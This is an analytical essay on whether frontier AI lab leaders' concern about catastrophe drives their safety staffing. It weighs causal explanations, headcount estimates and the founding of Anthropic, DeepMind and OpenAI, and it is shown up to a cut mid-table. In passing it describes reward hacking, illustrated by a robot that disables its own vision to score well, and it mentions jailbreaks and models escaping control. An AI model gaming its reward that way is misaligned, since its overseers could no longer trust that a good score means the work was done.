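# Do AI lab leaders' beliefs about risk determine safety staffing, or do funders, founders and employees shape both?

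## How could a leader's fear of AI and the size of a safety team be linked?

A few companies, known in the field as labs or frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders differ in how much they talk about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the labs differ in how many people they employ to prevent one. This may be because chief executives who fear the technology hire more people to make it safe. But a lab's co-founders, funders or employees could also have caused both the talk and the hiring, and so could an outside event that affected every lab at once.

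The answer matters to anyone who wants labs to do more safety work. If leaders' beliefs determine how many safety staff a lab has, persuading or replacing its chief executive should change that number. If founders, funders or employees determine it, a new chief executive may face the same pressures and make much the same choices. It may also be impossible to replace a leader against the staff's wishes. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he got the job back after a week that included what Fortune (2025) calls a mass employee revolt. Nobody else held the post long enough to show how a different chief executive would have treated OpenAI's safety teams.

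### What safety staff do, and what they are trying to prevent

Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend, and to find methods that will still work on more capable models. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Evaluation teams test what a model can do and what it tends to do. At Anthropic, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines what new models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Safeguards staff build filters for the product customers use, watch for misuse and write the rules for users.

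The boundary of safety work is less clear than this list suggests. When Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team, it named ten members who would study problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The team was part of a broader Safeguards organisation that builds deployment infrastructure and maintains user policies, and a count of safety staff could include only those ten or the whole organisation. The same problem arises on a larger scale at Google DeepMind, where the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of the work on the company's framework for severe risks in 2024. Two of the team's members, Shah and Farquhar (2026), report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that this work has since spread to a great many teams across Google, so counting only the original team would miss the growth.

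California gave "catastrophic risk" a legal definition in September 2025 with SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The definition covers the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

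When lab leaders talk about catastrophic risk, they often mean something much bigger than fifty casualties, up to human extinction. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half also gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A leader could take the risk of fifty casualties seriously and still think extinction fanciful. Because "catastrophic risk" here covers both, it matters which one a given leader means.

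### What leaders say and what they believe

People outside a lab can't see what its leader privately believes. They see stated concern, meaning what the leader says in public or the company writes in its documents. The audience for these statements includes investors, customers, policymakers and researchers choosing an employer.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) treats investors and customers as the audience that matters. If they hear that a technology could wipe out civilisation, they can infer that it is capable enough to handle work email, so the warning advertises the product whether or not the speaker intends it to. Serazio does not call the warnings insincere, but argues that even a sincere one can sell the product.

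Other critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. Alexander collects their theories: that the warnings are hype, that they distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or that they are a bid for regulation that only a few large companies could survive. Alexander's best evidence against all three is that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he worked outside the tech industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That seems close to decisive evidence that Amodei didn't make up the worry to sell Anthropic. It has less bearing on why he speaks as loudly as he does now, or why he chooses particular moments and audiences, and none on the sincerity of leaders who have no such early record.

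Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, concedes that the insiders who sound the alarm believe their own warnings, though nobody else need believe them. The concession carries more weight because Karpf is a sceptic. But Karpf was responding to a warning from inside the industry, and the sincerity of a lab's researchers does not establish whether its chief executive is sincere.

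One could instead infer leaders' beliefs from what they do. The economist Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, argues that a fertiliser company that found its product was a terrible carcinogen would stop making it, so AI leaders who truly feared a catastrophe would shut their companies. This argument works only if closing one lab would make the world safer. A leader who expects rivals to carry on could be terrified and still keep the lab open. Amodei described such a race in 2017.

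If a large safety team counts as proof that a leader is worried, then worried leaders will have large safety teams by definition, and there is no link left to investigate. So the comparison has to use what leaders say, although that is noisy evidence of what they believe. A recent law, SB 53, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could make company statements more honest, or just more cautious.

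### Sorting, reverse causation and common cause

Even if labs with more worried-sounding leaders did have larger safety teams, we could conclude less from that than it seems. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, gives an example in which a simple comparison, taken at face value, implies that hospitals make people sicker. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not.

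Sick people go to hospital, which can explain why patients are in worse health than other people. This is an example of sorting, in which people end up in a group because of traits they already have, and observers then credit or blame the group for those traits. It is also reverse causation, since bad health leads to the hospital stay and not the other way round. A common cause is a third factor that produces both things, as old age leads to both illness and hospital stays. Sorting and reverse causation are nearly the same for patients but distinct for labs. Sorting occurs when a worried researcher joins a lab because it already has a strong safety team, while reverse causation occurs when the safety team persuades the chief executive to give a speech about extinction.

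The same chapter splits the gap between two groups into a real effect and a leftover. Applied to labs, with D = 1 for a lab whose leader is worried and D = 0 for one whose leader is not, it reads:

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

E means an average and Y is the number of safety staff. Y₁ is the number a lab would have under a worried leader, and Y₀ is the number the same lab would have under an unworried one. The left side is the gap an observer sees. The first term on the right is what the leader's worry adds. The bracket is the gap that would exist even if every lab had an unworried leader, which economists call selection bias. Nobody has seen Anthropic under an unworried chief executive, so nobody can measure the bracket directly, and a sample of a few labs offers little help in estimating it.

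Leadership research has a poor record with this problem. Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues (2014) report in *Causality and endogeneity* that they checked a random sample of 110 leadership papers from top journals and found at least one threat to validity in 109. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which good relations between leaders and followers had no effect on whether followers wanted to quit, but other factors, such as personal traits and company policies, drove both. Good relations and wanting to quit still correlated at −0.50, which a careless reader would take for a solid finding. Once the researchers accounted for the other factors, the correlation was 0.02.

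### Five explanations

The direct path is the obvious reading:

*leader's belief → safety staffing*

The idea that a leader's beliefs about AI risk directly affect safety staffing has a respectable theory behind it. In 1984 Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed that top executives see their situation through what *Upper Echelons Theory* calls "highly personalized lenses", so a company's strategy partly reflects who runs it. On this account, a leader's belief leads to both safety hiring and stated concern, which is why outsiders see the two together even though the statements don't cause the hiring. If this is right, staffing should change after a leader changes their mind or the lab changes its leader.

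Founders could be a common cause:

*founders' shared worry → stated concern, and founders' shared worry → safety staffing*

A group of people who already fear AI start a company, make one of themselves chief executive and fill the early jobs from their own circle. The chief executive sounds worried because the whole group is worried. When the leader is also a founder, this looks almost identical to a case where the leader's own fear determines the size of the safety team. The test is whether the team would have been about the same size if another member of the group had become chief executive. If so, the group's shared fear explains the team's size.

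Funders could act on both as well:

*funder's worry → stated concern, and funder's worry → safety staffing*

A funder who gives money partly to reduce catastrophic risk might ask for a safety team as a condition of funding, or take a board seat and press for one. A leader who wants more funding then has reason to talk about risk in terms that funder will like. Alternatively, the funder may have chosen the lab because it already took safety seriously, in which case the money may have made the lab bigger without making it any more careful.

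Many of the people in these stories have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and many give priority to the risk from AI. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, says that only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, and that people in the movement helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the movement's account of its own achievements, and "helped" is vague, but it shows how one set of ideas could reach a lab through its founders, donors and recruits at once.

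Employees can produce the pattern by two routes:

*safety staff → stated concern*

*stated concern → worried recruits → safety staffing*

One possible link is reverse causation, in which staff persuade the leader, or the leader says what will keep them from leaving. Staff can also fail to persuade. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley showed executives a plan for a coalition of labs that would avert a catastrophic arms race, and recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how to raise money and win. Another possible link is sorting, in which the leader's words attract safety staff whatever the leader believes. A chief executive who privately thought the subject was nonsense could still fill a safety team by sounding frightened, at least until the recruits found out.

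Finally, something outside the labs could move all of them:

*shared event → stated concern at every lab, and shared event → safety staffing at every lab*

A shared event could increase both a leader's fear of AI and the size of the lab's safety team. The usual candidate is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had signed an open letter calling for a halt to the development of more powerful systems. A law can have a similar effect. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, assess their models against it and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using those models internally. Even a lab whose leader is unworried will therefore publish statements about catastrophe and pay people to work on it. A shared event can explain why leaders' talk of risk and safety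 staffing rise at all labs over the same few years. It is much worse at explaining why one lab has more of both than another at the same time, unless the labs reacted differently, and that difference would also need explaining.

### Several at once

All five explanations could be partly true, and they can reinforce one another. For example, worried founders attract a worried funder, whose money pays for safety researchers. The researchers bring their findings to the chief executive, who then gives more alarming interviews, which draw in more researchers. After a few years, there may be no clear way to say what share of the safety team is due to the leader, because each part depended on the others.

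The same person can also hold several of these roles. In 2017 Amodei was an employee at OpenAI, and told an interviewer that the safety team was so far just him and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. He later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. People who credit Anthropic's safety work to its leader and people who credit it to its founders may therefore both mean Amodei, but they would still disagree about what would happen if he left. Founders and funders who share his worry might keep the work going, while researchers who joined because of what he said might leave too.

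## Do labs with more worried leaders have larger safety teams?

To check whether labs with more worried leaders have larger safety teams, we would have to rank five leaders by stated concern and five labs by safety staffing, and both rankings are unreliable. Anthropic suggests a link, since it has a reputation as the most safety-minded lab and its chief executive warns of catastrophe more than most, but it is only one example.

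### What the five leaders have said

Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Semafor reported Amodei's view that world-transforming AI could be two years away and could plausibly seize power, help autocracies repress people or help individuals make bioweapons. Amodei did not think disaster was inevitable, and he criticised both "doomerism" and complacency.

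Elon Musk, who founded xAI, presented himself as a leading advocate for AI safety when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI countered that Musk had been fine with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it. The lawsuit gave Musk good reason to sound worried, but he had already signed the 2023 letter calling for a halt to more powerful systems.

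Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both backed the option of a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, sets out their conditions in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety. Several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. A leader can therefore support such a pause without expecting to carry it out.

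Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said less about the risks. In his July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", he acknowledged that the technology would raise new safety concerns, but he wrote far more about its benefits.

The ranking also depends on which statement we pick. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the document Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's chief executive had published a 20,000-word warning nine months earlier, but someone who had read only the filing would probably not guess that.

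### How many safety staff each lab has

The broadest count comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the estimate rough. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short online summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. The total leaves out Meta, and according to the summary, Olson did not disclose how the staff were counted or define a safety role.

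OpenAI is the only lab for which there is sworn testimony about the number of safety staff. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit that about 200 people work on safety there. The groups he described included safety systems (guardrails and evaluations), preparedness, alignment, model policy and some teams that focus on investigations. Lopatto and Field (2026) covered the trial for The Verge, and techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reproduces Field's item on Kolter.

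xAI is at the other extreme. Two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, that the company's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the chatbot. The reporters put similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals in the dozens.

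For the other three labs, there is little better evidence than a table of unsourced estimates from the EA Crux Project. It lists 50 to 100 or more safety staff at Anthropic, over 100 at Google DeepMind and 20 to 40 at Meta. Its estimate for OpenAI is 30 to 50, a quarter or less of Kolter's figure, which is a reason to distrust the other estimates.

The labs could easily clear this up by publishing their safety headcounts. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to list every team that works mainly on technical safety research and to give its approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two, but none of the three gave a headcount.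 The published answers have no figure for Google DeepMind, and xAI did not return the survey.

| Lab | Leader's statement | Safety staff | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, January 2026: AI could plausibly seize power or help individuals make bioweapons | 50–100 or more | EA Crux Project, undated estimate; jobs not specified |
| OpenAI | Altman, 2026: backs the option of a pause if rivals stop too | About 200 | Kolter, in court, 2026; safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations |
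| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, 2026: would support a pause if rivals stop too | Over 100 | EA Crux Project, undated estimate; jobs not specified |
| xAI | Musk, April 2026: presents himself in court as a leading advocate for AI safety | 2 or 3 for most of 2025 | Two sources of Siddiqui and colleagues; the team preventing major harms |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2025: superintelligence will raise new safety concerns | 20–40 | EA Crux Project, undated estimate; jobs not specified |

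### Why the counts disagree

Counts of OpenAI's safety staff range from 30 to 50, to "dozens", to about 200. All three could be honest counts, since they may include different people. Kolter's groups include investigators and the people who write the model spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. A count of alignment researchers would exclude both. An estimate based on published research will also miss anyone who works on safety part of the time or doesn't publish.

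Reorganisations also make safety staff harder to count. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of the research once done by OpenAI's dissolved Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, so a count by team name would show a loss even where the work continued. According to the anonymous blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026), OpenAI also disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members elsewhere in the company. Whether they still count as safety staff depends on what they do now.

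We can't tell whether Olson and Kolter counted the same jobs. If they did, subtracting Kolter's 200 and xAI's three from Olson's 373 leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

Safety staff as a share of all staff is even more uncertain, because total headcount is uncertain too. Intelligibberish puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and Anthropic at about 1,500. On those totals, Kolter's 200 people are 4.4% of OpenAI's staff, and Anthropic would need 67 safety staff to match that share. The estimate for Anthropic ranges from below 67 to well above it. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether Anthropic has a larger safety share than OpenAI, even though most people would feel surest about that comparison.

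The EA Crux Project gives Anthropic a safety share of about 20%, but 50 to 100 safety staff would be 20% of a company of 250 to 500 people. The project must have divided by the number of research staff, or by Anthropic's total headcount at a much earlier date.

A lab's safety share of all staff can also fall without any safety researchers leaving. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the jobs labs advertised in early March 2026. Research made up 7% of open roles at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic, while sales and related work made up 28% and 31%. They caution that one posting can lead to ten hires or none, so these are not staff counts. Still, if a lab hires in roughly those proportions, its safety share will shrink as it grows. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it did so with the same 200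 safety staff, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%.

How much does all this matter for the link with leaders' concern? Suppose we rank the five leaders from most to least worried as Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg. Others would order them differently, but it will do for a test. The rank correlation between two orderings is

1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of labs and d is the difference between a lab's two ranks. It equals 1 if the orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the team sizes in the table, the squared differences add up to 24 and the correlation is −0.2, so the labs with more worried leaders have slightly smaller teams. If we swap Kolter's figure for the lower estimate of OpenAI's safety staff, the correlation becomes 0.2. If we use the EA Crux Project's safety shares and put xAI last, it becomes 0.4, and if we then drop xAI,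 it becomes a perfect 1. Anyone who wants a pattern can have one, and so can anyone who doesn't.

### Safety's share of published research

Publications are easier to count than safety staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog analysis from January 2026, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. The author gave the titles to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each piece was about safety, capabilities or something else. A piece counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded up to one. The author then fitted a curve for each lab to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

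Google DeepMind had a lower share than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, but Anthropic's had fallen steadily. The author concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Amodei kept talking about risk as the share fell. This counts against the direct path only if publications track staff, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. Anthropic's alignment researchers publish much of their work on a separate site, which the analysis left out. Labs also don't publish most of their research on making frontier models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models. The biggest fault of the analysis, according to its author, is that it compares DeepMind papers with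 posts on OpenAI's front page, which are a different sort of publication.

Safety's share of a lab's publications can fall without any change in staffing. If a lab has 20 safety researchers who publish ten papers and 80 capabilities researchers who are allowed to publish only ten, safety makes up half of the output but a fifth of the researchers. If the lab later lets the capabilities side publish thirty product posts instead, safety falls to a quarter of the output. The author thinks something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the people behind products such as Claude Code became more vocal. I find that explanation more likely than a real decline in safety staffing, but the data fit both.

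### xAI: a worried founder and a tiny team

xAI is the clearest misfit. Musk has warned about AI for years, yet the team responsible for preventing major harms could have shared a taxi. Siddiqui and colleagues describe other people with safety duties, including a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, so "two or three" is a narrow count. But three of those leaders announced their departures in early December 2025. The same month, xAI built its image-editing tools into the social network X, and its chatbot, Grok, produced a flood of sexualised images of real people. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs. Then Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

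The hiring push may have made the 2025 headcount out of date, but outside assessments have been critical. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. xAI had not answered the survey, which may partly explain the lack of evidence. By then Musk had already merged the company into SpaceX. In September it released a new model with what *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) called safety upgrades. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported in October that the company's new name would be SpaceXSI. In November two state attorneys general sued Musk's businesses, arguing that they had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

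Whether this refutes the direct path depends on what Musk believes. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Another former employee, Devin Kim, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These are accusations from people who left on bad terms or spoke anonymously. If they are accurate, though, Musk had a great deal of influence over safety at xAI and used it to keep safety work small.

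Musk might also sincerely fear extinction and see content filters as a separate, rather petty matter. That would explain the images better than it explains the staffing, because the tiny team's remit included cyberweapons. xAI is strong evidence that stated concern is a poor guide to safety staffing, but much weaker evidence that leaders don't matter. Even so, those who think leaders' beliefs directly determine staffing can't infer from the small team that Musk was never worried, since that would make the link true by definition.

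### Meta: less talk and a better grade

Meta seems to be the opposite case. Zuckerberg has voiced less concern than the other leaders, yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that cover catastrophic risks. Meta also told the institute it has one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

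Meta's climb overstates its improvement. Its grade rose only from D to D+, while xAI and Z.ai, which had also held a D, dropped to F and D−. Meta still got an F for existential safety, the part of the index closest to what leaders mean when they talk about extinction, and the institute criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish and how they behave, so a lab can raise its grade by writing a better framework with the staff it already has. Meta also had an outside reason to write one. The institute notes that five labs, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A lab can therefore improve its safety documents under a chief executive who says little about catastrophe, as Meta did, but it is unknown whether Meta hired anyone to do so.

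Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If we took Zhao's view, rather than Zuckerberg's, as the lab's stated concern, Meta would look less like an exception.

### The case for the direct path

The weak correlation is little evidence against a direct effect of leaders' beliefs on staffing, because headcounts this unreliable could hide a strong relationship. Leaders' beliefs also have an obvious way to affect staffing, consistent with Hambrick and Mason's theory of top executives. A chief executive can set the budget, decide how many people each team may hire, choose who runs safety and settle arguments over computing power. A leader who thinks catastrophe is likely will see more value in hiring another safety researcher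 than one who thinks it fanciful, and should approve more hires.

Decisions that require a lab to give something up are better evidence of its leader's priorities than speeches. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. This is his own account, given years later, but the delay was long for a company that had not yet released a product.

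A more recent example has a clearer public record. On November 30, 2026, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. If so, Anthropic chose to delay and was not responding to an emergency that would have forced any chief executive to stop.

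Delaying a model without waiting for the rest of the industry was also a surprising choice for a company about to sell shares. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors a month earlier that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve itself, and that slowing down would work only if the whole industry did it. A leader who wasn't worried about risk would have had little reason to delay the model, except perhaps for good publicity.

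The delay may have been a small sacrifice, though. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. More importantly for the question of staffing, Anthropic could have delayed without hiring a single safety researcher. The delay is evidence about team size only if we assume that a leader who will give up six weeks for safety will also pay for a larger safety team, which seems likely to me.

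It is also unclear how much of the decision was Amodei's. He announced it and gave the reasons, but he shares control of Anthropic with the other founders, who might have made the same choice without him.

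## Do the founders' backgrounds explain both?

Anthropic's founders had worked on AI together for years before they started the company, so much of what outsiders credit to Amodei as chief executive may have begun before he took that role.

Founders who already worry about AI bring research problems they want to solve and colleagues to hire, so a lab can have both stated concern and safety staff from its first day.

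If this common-cause argument is right, safety staff should make up a large share of all staff at such a lab while it is small. That share should stay high as long as the founders stay, and fall if they leave, even if the chief executive remains the same.

### What Anthropic's founders did before Anthropic

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems more than four years before Anthropic existed. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at Google Brain at the time. Their four co-authors included Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

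The paper is milder than Amodei's later essays. Its authors expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial and thought accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence. Amodei was also wary of publicity. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe an argument in early 2016 at the San Francisco house Amodei shared with Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy tied to effective altruism. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted AI developers to tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that this was wise, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. He later became much more outspoken although his background had not changed, so a founder's background can explain why he worries but does not explain well how outspoken he is about it.

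Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and led its safety team before he took charge of research. According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, the team feared before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach human-level general intelligence. That fear helped delay a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. Tech Brew reports that Amodei's main safety demand during the Microsoft deal concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter that would have required OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that came closer to building human-level general intelligence safely.

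Anthropic recognises seven co-founders in its stock-market filing, and Lichtenberg (2026) lists them in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The filing leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since the start, though many people also call him a co-founder. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes several founders' ties to effective altruism, including the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities.

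| Founder | Earlier work at OpenAI | Tie to effective altruism that Transformer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led the safety team, then research, including GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Signed the pledge |
| Daniela Amodei | Recruiting and management; co-led the language-model project; oversaw safety and policy | Married to Karnofsky |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research | None |
| Jack Clark | Directed policy | Signed the pledge |
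| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | None |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant on how models improve with size | None |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on how models improve with size | None |
| Benjamin Mann | Worked on GPT-3 | Wrote a 2019 post on why he identified as an effective altruist |

Four of the eight had run safety, interpretability or policy work, while the other four were better known for making models bigger. The founders might not have accepted that division. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, lists several of OpenAI's commercial breakthroughs that began as safety projects, including the scaling laws Kaplan and McCandlish worked on, which are formulas for how models improve with size. Counting scaling research as safety work raises the share of founders who came from safety from about half to nearly all.

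Effective altruism can't be the only thing the founders shared, since Transformer reports no individual tie to it for four of them. All seven official co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but many rich people make large pledges without belonging to the movement. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from it, despite Dario's pledge and Daniela's marriage. People who had watched GPT-3 improve up close could also have become worried about powerful AI without the influence of effective altruism.

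### Who left OpenAI with them

The founders had begun to choose Anthropic's staff before they resigned. In a secret chat group, seven of them discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kevin Roose's account in The Atlantic. In talks they called "The Divorce", they then negotiated with OpenAI over how many of its employees could follow them and how long each side had to wait before recruiting from the other. In December 2020 they announced their departure at a staff video meeting, and OpenAI cut off their access before the meeting ended.

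Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen other employees who left with the Amodeis within weeks. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread from the time, tracks the exits using commenters' reports and LinkedIn profiles. It names Tom Henighan, who had worked on technical safety, and dates Nicholas Joseph's departure to January 2021 and Amanda Askell's to February. All three went to Anthropic.

However, none of the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment team joined Anthropic in the split. Christiano, who led the team, left OpenAI at about the same time but went elsewhere. Anthropic got OpenAI's head of interpretability, much of its policy team and several people who had built GPT-3. This fits the claim that founders bring their colleagues, but many of those colleagues weren't full-time safety researchers.

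Accounts differ on whether worry about AI brought this group together. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Amodei and Altman. Hagey and Jin give more weight to power and credit. Amodei told Altman that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. *Anthropic AI* (Matuschak) quotes a 2021 Financial Times report that traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment.

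A feud could explain why these people left, but not what they did next. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market companies", which sell products, with "public-good companies", which would do safety research and deal with the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the ideal lab would be 75% public good and 25% market, so he was planning for a lot of safety work before Anthropic had a product or announced any investment.

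The plan seems to have carried over into the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Its first announced funding, $124 million, came on 28 May 2021, months after the founders had left OpenAI. Investors are therefore unlikely to have imposed the safety team on reluctant founders. But the founders were discussing where to raise money before they resigned, so they may have designed the company partly with likely backers in mind.

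### Three other founding stories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had warned at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as the top risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Yet DeepMind had no dedicated technical safety group until about 2016, two years after Google bought the company, when it hired researchers such as Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna.

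OpenAI's founders were at least as outspoken. Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon in October 2014, and in February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They announced OpenAI that December with $1 billion in pledges, some from the founders.

OpenAI's safety team was still small in 2017, when Amodei counted two people on it, with a third about to arrive. Hagey and Jin put OpenAI's staff at 60 that year, before a round of firings. The safety team was therefore 3.3% of staff, or 5% with the new arrival. Fortune (2024) describes OpenAI as having employed many researchers on the safety of advanced AI since its founding. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's count, unless many people outside his team were also doing safety work.

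Safe Superintelligence is the purest case but also the least informative. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. A year earlier, he and Leike had written in OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The new company called safe superintelligence its only product and said it would advance safety and capabilities together. By September 2024 it had raised $1 billion and had about ten employees. The share of its staff working on safety could be 100% or far less, depending on whether people who make its models more capable count as safety staff.

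| Lab and founding date | Early statement of concern | First safety hire or team | First outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Legg's thesis, 2008 | Dedicated group, about 2016 | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, about 2010–11 |
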